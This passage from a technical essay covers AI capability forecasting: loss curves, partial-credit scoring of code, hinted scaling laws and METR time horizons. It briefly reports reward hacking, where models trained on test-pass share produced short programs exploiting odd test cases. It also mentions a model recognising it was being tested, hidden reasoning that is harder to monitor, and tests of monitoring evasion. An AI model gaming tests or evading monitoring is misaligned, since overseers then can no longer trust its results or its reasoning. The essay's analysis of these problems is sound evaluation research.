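The most important for forecasting is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

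| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to about 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

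A curve that converts loss into a coding score therefore holds for only one approach to later training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, cites evidence from the evaluation group METR that the conversion has also changed over time. OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

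Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily manipulate the loss. According to 机器之心, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train on a somewhat different objective, and get a worse loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To make a model look worse on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results.

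The third is that a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour was less common in its larger recent models: scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also concedes that one reason to limit loss is that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

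According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better training methods have made total compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations. A scaling law based on compute and fitted to last year's models would miss those improvements in training, while measuring likelihood would at least capture the ones that affect pretraining. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

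## Partial credit and hints

Likelihood scoring uses programs that somebody else wrote. An evaluator can also give partial credit for what a model's own failed programs get right. Another option is to make the problem easier, for example by revealing part of a solution, until the model sometimes passes all the tests.

### The share of tests passed

The simplest partial credit for code is the share of tests a program passes. A program that passes seven of ten tests gets 0.7 instead of 0. Computing this score takes little extra work, since the evaluator runs the tests anyway.

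A model's average share of tests passed can be far higher than its pass rate, but never lower, because a program that passes every test gets full marks. Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a number is prime, and three of the ten test numbers are prime. A placeholder program that always returns `False` passes seven tests. A program that uses the right method but swaps `True` and `False` passes none, although it needs only a trivial correction.

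| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What it writes | The stub, every time | A correct program 40% of the time, the swapped one 60% |
| Average share of tests passed | 70% | 40% |
| Pass rate | 0% | 40% |

Model A ranks first under partial credit, and taking more samples would only confirm this wrong ranking. Looking at each test separately would help, because a model's pass rate can't exceed its success rate on the test it fails most often, which is 0% for model A and 40% for model B.

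The score also depends on how many tests check the same thing. If 90 of 100 tests use ordinary lists and ten use empty ones, a program that fails only on empty lists gets 0.9. Adding 80 more tests with empty lists would lower its score to 0.5. Under pass/fail scoring, the program would fail in both cases.

### Training models on partial credit

In reinforcement learning with a strict pass/fail reward, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Several developers have therefore rewarded the share of tests passed instead. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on three models, using problems from LiveCodeBench and the programming site LeetCode. They trained one of the models with two algorithms, GRPO and RLOO.

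| Model (algorithm) | pass@1, strict reward | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, strict reward | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (GRPO) | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (RLOO) | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (GRPO) | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (GRPO) | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

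Partial credit gave no reliable gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons. In the first comparison, it sped up early training, but the advantage faded. Giving harder tests more weight, or switching to the strict reward a third of the way through training, didn't reliably beat using the strict reward throughout either.

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs pass nearly all tests or nearly none because the tests are so strongly correlated. In groups of attempts with differing scores, 47% of programs passed some tests but not others. The problem was that passing a higher share of tests often didn't mean a program was closer to being correct.

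To show this, they took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed, and asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each attempt with a correct program. It labelled some attempts as fixable and others as dead ends, for example because they used the wrong algorithm or were too slow. Of these problems, 318 had both kinds of attempt. On 116 of those, a dead end passed more tests than any fixable attempt. One brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time.

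These labels come from an AI model and may be wrong, but a second experiment didn't depend on them. Li and colleagues measured how a single training step on the failed attempts would change the probability of a correct program. On average the probability hardly changed, because some attempts raised it and others lowered it.

A score that makes a poor training reward can still be a useful measurement, because models not trained on it are unlikely to exploit it. The score is harder to trust once developers train on it. In *CodeForge-MA*, Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded the share of tests passed and repeatedly got very short programs that exploited odd cases in the tests. They prevented this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

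### Weighted subtasks

For longer tasks, evaluators can divide the work into subtasks and give each a weight. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) did this for 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. They gave ten open models three attempts at each task and added up the weights of the subtasks each agent completed.

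One software task is to fix a program that sends far too many database queries. The agent gets 0.25 for identifying the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that does everything except pass the tests gets 0.80. An agent that finds the cause and then changes nothing might get 0.45, because the data are still intact. The researchers chose the weights, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.80 doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the chance of success.

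On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. On document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of similar length.

Partial credit added little here, although it should be most useful when full success is rare. On the longest tasks, the ten models averaged 0.59 for weighted subtasks and 0.53 for full success, so a failed attempt earned only about 0.13 on average. Even a score that is continuous in principle can be close to zero for every weak model. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.07 for weighted subtasks and 0.06 for full success, so its failed attempts earned almost nothing.

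The two scores also ranked some models differently. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B beat Qwen3 30B on weighted subtasks, 0.58 to 0.55, but completed 41% of the tasks, compared with Qwen's 48%. The margin of error on each success rate was about nine percentage points, so this reversal may be due to chance.

### Checklists

Writing subtasks by hand for every task is slow. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) uses one language model to write a checklist for each task from its instructions and official tests. A second model reads the log of an agent's actions and marks each item as met, not met or impossible to tell. The score is the number of items marked met divided by the number marked either met or not met.

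In one task, the agent had to create a software package and serve it from a package server. One failed attempt still scored 0.67 because it met four of the six grading items. The package had the right name and version, and its code worked, but the agent never built it for distribution or started the server.

Checklists did reveal some differences that pass/fail scores miss. Qin and colleagues compared agents with and without extra written instructions for a task. Among the 879 pairs in which both attempts failed, the instructions raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 21% and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 19%.

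But the checklist scores were only loosely related to success. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had the higher score about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 62% for a single overall grade from the same judging model, and guessing would give 50%. The correlation between checklist scores and people's ratings of progress was 0.38.

Part of the difficulty is that the log often doesn't show whether the work is right. People who read only the logs gave failed attempts an average of 7.9 out of 10 and successful ones 8.9. On SWE-bench Verified, Qin and colleagues compared a successful and a failed attempt at each of 74 tasks, and 58 pairs tied. In one pair, both attempts met every item, and only the official tests showed which had failed.

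A second version of the score therefore adds the official result as an extra item, so a failed attempt that meets all nine items on a checklist gets 9/10 instead of a perfect score. The extra item doesn't help anyone judge how close the attempt was.

### Similarity to a reference solution

An evaluator who doesn't want to run the code at all can compare it with a reference solution. BLEU, the similarity score from machine translation, does this badly for programs. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to improve it by averaging four scores:

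CodeBLEU = 0.25·(BLEU) + 0.25·(weighted BLEU) + 0.25·(syntax match) + 0.25·(data-flow match).

Weighted BLEU counts programming keywords such as `return` five times as much as other tokens. Syntax match is the share of the reference's grammatical structure that also appears in the new program, ignoring names. Data-flow match is the share of the reference's links between variables that also appear in the new program. Two variables are linked if, for example, the value of one is calculated from the other.

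In one example, a program differs from the reference only in the name of a variable. Its four scores are 75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100, which average 88.04, so a correct program loses about 12 points because of a variable name. In another example, a program that should return the average of some numbers returns the wrong variable, but it gets 95.47 for BLEU and 100 for syntax. If its weighted BLEU is about the same as its BLEU, a data-flow match above about 61 would be enough for this wrong program to score higher than the correct one.

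Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU agreed with programmers' ratings better than BLEU or exact matching did. Its agreement with test results is much weaker. *MATCH* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.21 between CodeBLEU and the share of tests passed on a large set of Python programs.

*CONCUR* (2026) evaluated models on concurrent programs, in which several operations run at once. Most models had a CodeBLEU score between 0.45 and 0.58. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B scored between 0.47 and 0.50 even though their programs very rarely passed. Because the best models scored only a little higher, CodeBLEU leaves very little room for a trend.

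### Credit beyond the pass mark

Partial credit usually reaches its maximum at full success, so it can't separate models that nearly always succeed. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined this problem by rescoring published results. It sorted each benchmark's top models into tiers of statistically indistinguishable models, so more tiers mean a more informative ranking.

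Two of the benchmarks have a natural continuous score. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points and there is no perfect answer. In SWE-fficiency, agents try to make real software run faster. The table gives the number of tiers among the top ten models on ALE-Bench and all seven models on SWE-fficiency.

| Scoring method | ALE-Bench | SWE-fficiency |
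|---|---|---|
| Official continuous score | 3 | 1 |
| Pass/fail against a human result | 1 | 4 |
| Partial credit up to the human result | 1 | 5 |
| Credit above the human result as well | 3 | 4 |

On ALE-Bench, the human result was the median contestant's. Five models passed this mark on 39 of the 40 problems, so partial credit below it did little to distinguish them. When Dong and colleagues instead required models to match the contest winner, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem, which made those models indistinguishable from one another.

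SWE-fficiency shows that a continuous score can be worse than pass/fail if the evaluator averages it badly. Its official score is a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of the speedups. Very low values dominate this mean. For example, suppose two models each fail one task out of ten, and a failure counts as a speedup of 0.1. The first makes the other nine programs run twice as fast, and the second makes them four times as fast. The second model's ordinary average is about twice the first's (3.61 versus 1.81), but its harmonic mean is only about 18% higher (0.82 versus 0.69).

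An ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because a few huge values can dominate it. With a linear score on ALE-Bench, 79% of the total came from the top 5% of tasks. Dong and colleagues therefore use a logarithm:

score = ln(J/J₀) / ln(J₁/J₀),

where J is the measured result, J₀ is a baseline and J₁ is a strong human result. If the human made the program four times as fast, a twofold speedup scores 0.5 and a 16-fold speedup scores 2. As with log pass rates, equal ratios count equally. They limit the score to between 0 and 3, because otherwise a task on which the human achieved almost nothing could swamp the rest. If the human speedup was 1.001, a speedup of just 1.1 would score 95.

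This works only when the task produces a quantity that can keep improving. The tests for 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, compare such a quantity with a threshold and discard it. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks and kept the quantity. On one task, all the runs from three models passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 for the other two. They found no such tests in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the usual goal is to fix a bug.

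On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents scored within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and no pair differed significantly. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Correcting for this reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

### Making a problem easier by degrees

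With hints, the evaluator can keep the strict standard and change how much help the model gets. *Hinted Scaling Laws* defines a hint level, H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark and higher values mean more help. The Stanford researchers behind it tested three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a reference solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution but hides randomly chosen words. At H = 0.3, 70% of the words are hidden.
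- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the weaker model writes its answer.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution so that the model couldn't simply copy it.

Logit mixing uses the raw scores, or logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The evaluator multiplies the teacher's logits by H and adds the result to the weaker model's logits. Suppose the weaker model gives a wrong token a logit of 2 and the right token a logit of 0, while the teacher gives them 0 and 4. At temperature 1, the probability of the right token is 12% at H = 0, 50% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1.

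Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored close to zero without help. One test ran Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Without hints, accuracy stayed near zero until about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%.

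### One curve for scale and hints

More help had much the same effect on accuracy as a larger model. The researchers therefore fitted both with a single S-shaped curve:

accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and C is training compute. L and U are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is a floor for models that only succeed by luck. The three β values control how fast accuracy rises with compute and hints, and where the rise begins. To forecast the original benchmark, the researchers fit the curve to small models at every hint level and then set H to 0.

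In an invented example, the curve has no floor and its limits are 0 and 1, so the expression inside σ is the log-odds of success.

| Training compute | No hint (H = 0) | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 10^20 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 62% |

A few hundred attempts are enough to measure the hinted scores but not the unhinted ones, which are too low. At H = 1, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds from −1.0 to 0.5, a gain of 1.5. At 10^20 operations, going from H = 0.5 to H = 1 raises them from −2.5 to 0.5, so a full unit of hint adds 6. The forecast for a model with 10^23 operations and no hint starts from 0.5, subtracts 6 for the missing hint and adds 3 × 1.5 for the extra compute, which gives log-odds of −1, or an accuracy of 27%.

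The calculation assumes that the last part of the hint helps as much as the first. If removing the help between H = 0.5 and H = 0 caused a drop of 4 units instead of 3, the forecast would be 12%. Small models' unhinted scores are the natural check on this assumption, but they are the hardest scores to measure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main forecast used logit mixing on GSM8K. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reference solution in its prompt. The researchers used Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the accuracy of a model trained with 10^23 operations. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy, 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction that was 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced that error to 12 points.

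This is a thousandfold extrapolation, which was the minimum for OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast on HumanEval. The main difference is that OpenAI made its prediction before training finished, whereas the Delphi results were already known.

The researchers also tested truncation and masking on four families of finished models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3. The questions came from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects. Across these tests and the Delphi tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

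That comparison somewhat favors hints, because the ordinary curve had almost no usable data. When two small Qwen2.5 models scored close to zero, the curve predicted nearly 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The main results also left out cases in which every model scored above zero without hints, where an ordinary forecast has more usable data. However, hints also gave better forecasts than pass@k, another way of getting higher scores from weak models.

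Several details affected the accuracy:

- **Type of hint.** Truncation and masking were each far off when extrapolating beyond a factor of ten in compute on Delphi, one too low and the other too high. Their average did well because the errors partly cancelled. Many small models couldn't use the help at all: below 10^22 operations, none scored above 12% under truncation even with the whole solution in view.
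- **Repeated training runs.** The logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over models trained from different random starting points. With only the original run at each size, the average error was 10.2 points.
- **The teacher.** With Qwen2.5, logit mixing helped smaller models more than larger ones, because they were less sure of their own choices and deferred to the teacher more often. Some small models then outscored larger ones, and the forecast failed.

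Hints also reduced the number of attempts needed to rank models that were almost equally weak. One hinted attempt per problem ranked them as accurately as five or six unhinted attempts. Ranking models by the likelihood they assigned to the reference solutions was less accurate than either method, and on Humanity's Last Exam it was no better than chance.

### Hints for coding agents

None of these tests involved code. Truncation and masking should be easy to apply to HumanEval, which has a reference solution for every problem, but the first half of a short program may reveal nearly all of the solution. The method also needs either correct solutions with understandable reasoning or a teacher that can already do the task, and neither exists for abilities that no model or person has yet demonstrated.

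In the closest test on code, *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which base models would become the best coding agents after further training. SWE-bench Verified can't be used to rank the base models directly, because they can't reliably use the tools and so score close to zero. HumanEval scores weren't a good predictor either. Across ten models, the rank correlation between a base model's HumanEval score and its SWE-bench Verified score after training was −0.39.

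Yu and colleagues took records of successful attempts by strong agents and ran the tests after every change to the code to find the decisive step, the first one after which all the tests passed. They then gave each base model the record up to just before that step and let it continue. Any continuation that passed the tests counted as a success.

With 16 tries from each starting point, using records from SWE-bench Verified itself, the rank correlation with the finished models' scores was 0.988. For ten models, this means only one pair of neighbours was swapped. Records from a different benchmark still gave 0.952. With 32 tries, the correlation on SWE-bench Verified fell to 0.906, because the best models solved up to 84% of the problems and two of them tied.

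This method ranks existing models but doesn't predict their scores. It also starts models from only one point in the strong agent's record, just before success, when the agent may already have found the bug and written most of the fix. To forecast scores as *Hinted Scaling Laws* does, evaluators would also have to start models from earlier points and measure how quickly the success rate falls as models get less help.

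## What the choice of scale does to a capability trend

The shape of a capability trend depends on the scale, so two people can agree on the pass rate of every model in a series and still disagree about the trend. In this invented series, a developer releases a model every six months and measures its pass rate on the same problem.

| Model | Pass rate (p) | ln p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | −6.00 | −6 |
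| 2 | 1.8% | −4.02 | −4 |
| 3 | 11.9% | −2.13 | −2 |
| 4 | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 5 | 88.1% | −0.13 | 2 |
| 6 | 98.2% | −0.02 | 4 |

On an ordinary percentage axis, the first three models look weak, and then the pass rate jumps by 76 points in two releases. On a chart of ln p, progress looks fast at first and then almost stops, with the second model adding 1.98 and the last adding 0.11. In log-odds, each model after the first adds exactly 2. A fourth scale, −ln(1 − p), shows progress speeding up with each release.

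All of these charts are correct, so a claim that progress was sudden or is slowing down means little unless we know the scale.

### Any rising curve can be made straight

If the pass rate always rises with time, so that p = f(t), then plotting f⁻¹(p) against time gives a straight line. Because this works for any rising curve, finding a smooth scale afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the result. This objection applies to the "mirage" experiments, in which researchers rescored jumps that others had already published.

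The best reply is that some scales predict the results of models that weren't used to choose them. In the table, the first three values of ln p are almost evenly spaced, so a forecaster might extend them in a straight line. Adding 1.89 for each new model gives a forecast of 79% for model 4, which actually reaches 50%, and an impossible 524% for model 5. Extending the log-odds in a straight line predicts both results correctly, but only because the series was invented to be evenly spaced in log-odds. It also helps if one scale works for many problems, since a transformation tailored to one problem will usually bend the curves for others.

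Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this kind of test to real trends. The researchers fit each candidate curve to the models released up to a certain date, use it to predict later models, then move the date forward and repeat. Before comparing the curves, they chose prediction error over the next six months as their main criterion.

A scale can also be useful because it matches something people value. The plain pass rate matters to someone who will ask once and use the answer. The log pass rate suits someone who pays for each attempt, because −ln p is the log of 1/p, the average number of attempts per success.

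### Ability minus difficulty

Log-odds are also the basis of item response models, which come from educational testing. These give each AI model an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, d:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s·(θ − d).

The slope, s, determines how sharply the pass rate rises as ability increases past the problem's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the pass rate is 50%. With a slope of 1, one problem would produce the invented series if each new model had 2 more units of ability than the one before.

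This makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 98.2% on the easy benchmark and 11.9% on the hard one. Its log-odds are 4 and −2, so the hard benchmark is 6 units more difficult. If a second model scores 88.1% on the easy benchmark, its log-odds are 2, so its ability is 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty. If a third model scores 26.9% on the hard benchmark, its log-odds are −1, so its ability is 1 unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty and 5 units above the easy benchmark's. The third model is therefore 3 units more able than the second.

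*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to combine about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Its method, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, treats each benchmark like a single problem with one difficulty and one slope. When older benchmarks saturate, harder ones can continue the trend.

The index has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.6 units a year on the original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which score 137 and 150 on the published index.

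Small differences between leading models may not be real. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, with an interval of 149.0 to 157.0. The uncertainty can be much larger for weak models. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023, scored 84.9, with an interval of 33 to 100.

The index also relies on one number to describe a model, although a model may improve at mathematics but not at long software projects. It can't detect rare successes on its own, either. If a model scores 0% on the only benchmark for a new ability, its results on easier tests may raise its index score, but they don't show whether its pass rate on the new ability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

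### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt the task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives a compact version of the formula, which in log-odds is

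ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·(ln h − ln t),

where t is the human time for a task, β is the slope and h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is an item response model in which a task's difficulty is ln t and the model's ability is ln h. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon isn't the time the AI spends working, which is usually several times shorter than the human time when it succeeds.

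*BRIDGE* (2026) reverses the procedure. It estimates task difficulty from AI results, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert that difficulty into predicted human time.

METR usually plots the horizon on a logarithmic axis. Lee lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 makes up three quarters of the rise on a linear axis, but 19% on a logarithmic axis, where it is 2 of about 10.5 doublings.

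A straight line on that axis means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave the first published estimate of the doubling time, about seven months. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6-fold |
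| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The new estimates were lower for two early versions of GPT-4 and higher for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made the trend line steeper. The old and new doubling times also come from somewhat different sets of models.

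METR published its latest update in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time is about 110 days, or tenfold growth per year. It falls within January's interval of 107 to 161 days, so it doesn't by itself show that the trend since 2023 has steepened.

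### The slope is firmer than the level

Individual horizon estimates are very uncertain, especially for the best models, because METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit. Lee reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The human times were also uncertain, because METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

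Many of these errors affect the level of the line more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up by the same distance on a log axis and leaves its slope unchanged.

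An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's strongest human testers worked on the hardest tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

### Equal ratios of human time are not equal steps for an AI

On a log axis, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes counts the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting AI difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve, instead of a straight line in the log of human time.

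The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for the AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families of related tasks and predicted the results on them. The curve had a better average score than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

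Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched the horizons from the standard straight-line method, and matched them more closely than the pair's corrected horizons did. METR's line may therefore track ability better than it tracks human time. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line method would miss.

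Critics also dispute whether hours on these tasks correspond to hours of ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because they must be scorable by computer and involve no other people or agents. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons for real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If so, the slope may not carry over to real work either.

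### Estimates of acceleration

A time horizon that doubles every four months curves upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a log axis. Researchers looking for acceleration usually take the logarithm first. On that scale, an upward bend means the doubling time is getting shorter. An exponential curve fitted to the logarithm would imply double-exponential growth in hours.

In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The most accurate forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate.

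The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, so the benchmark may not measure what reasoning models do best. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did accelerate all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models.

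The size of an acceleration also depends on the scale. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best index score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. The first figure refers to index points per year and the second to doublings per year, so they need not match.

METR published the most recent estimate on 5 November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data for more than two months. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

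Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. An earlier estimate, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

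Changing the units of the index would not affect the figure of 1.9, because both growth rates would change by the same factor, but stretching one end of the scale would affect it. If a point above 150 took only half as much real progress as a point below 150, steady progress would appear to double in speed. Combining many benchmarks makes such a distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but the data had a single clean change in the trend.

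### What a pass rate of 1% is worth

A rise in pass rate from 0.01% to 1% is an important warning, but a user who needs one reliable answer still gets a wrong one 99 times out of 100.

The improvement cuts the average number of attempts per success from 10,000 to 100. At 5 cents an attempt, the average cost of a success falls from $500 to $5. This is valuable if attempts are cheap and somebody can check them. A programmer with a thorough set of tests could use such a model, and so could an attacker who can tell at once when an attempt to break into a computer system has worked. Repeated attempts don't help if each one might delete a customer's data.

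How soon a model will become reliable depends on the scale on which its pass rate rises in a straight line. Suppose multiplying training compute by some factor raised the pass rate from 0.01% to 1%, and the developer keeps multiplying compute by that factor.

| Further steps in compute | Log-odds rise steadily | −ln p follows a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 32% |
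| 3 | 99.99% | 56% |

Under the power law, each step halves −ln p, so reaching 99% takes about nine steps instead of two. The two measured pass rates are therefore enough to warn that the ability is coming, but not to predict when anyone could depend on it.

Time horizons have the same problem. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The middle column below uses METR's formula with an invented slope of β = 0.6. The last column uses a curve from *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with task length, so ln p falls in proportion to length.

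| Required success rate | METR's formula | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 13 hours |
| 99% | about 1 minute | 35 minutes |

METR reports 80% horizons as well as 50% ones, and the two have grown at similar rates. It doesn't report 99% horizons because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### At least one success or success every time

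Pass@k gives credit if any of k attempts succeeds. A company that runs the same task every day cares more about whether every attempt succeeds. If attempts at a given problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. For ten attempts, this is 35% when p is 90% and 90% when p is 99%, although pass@10 is practically 100% in both cases.

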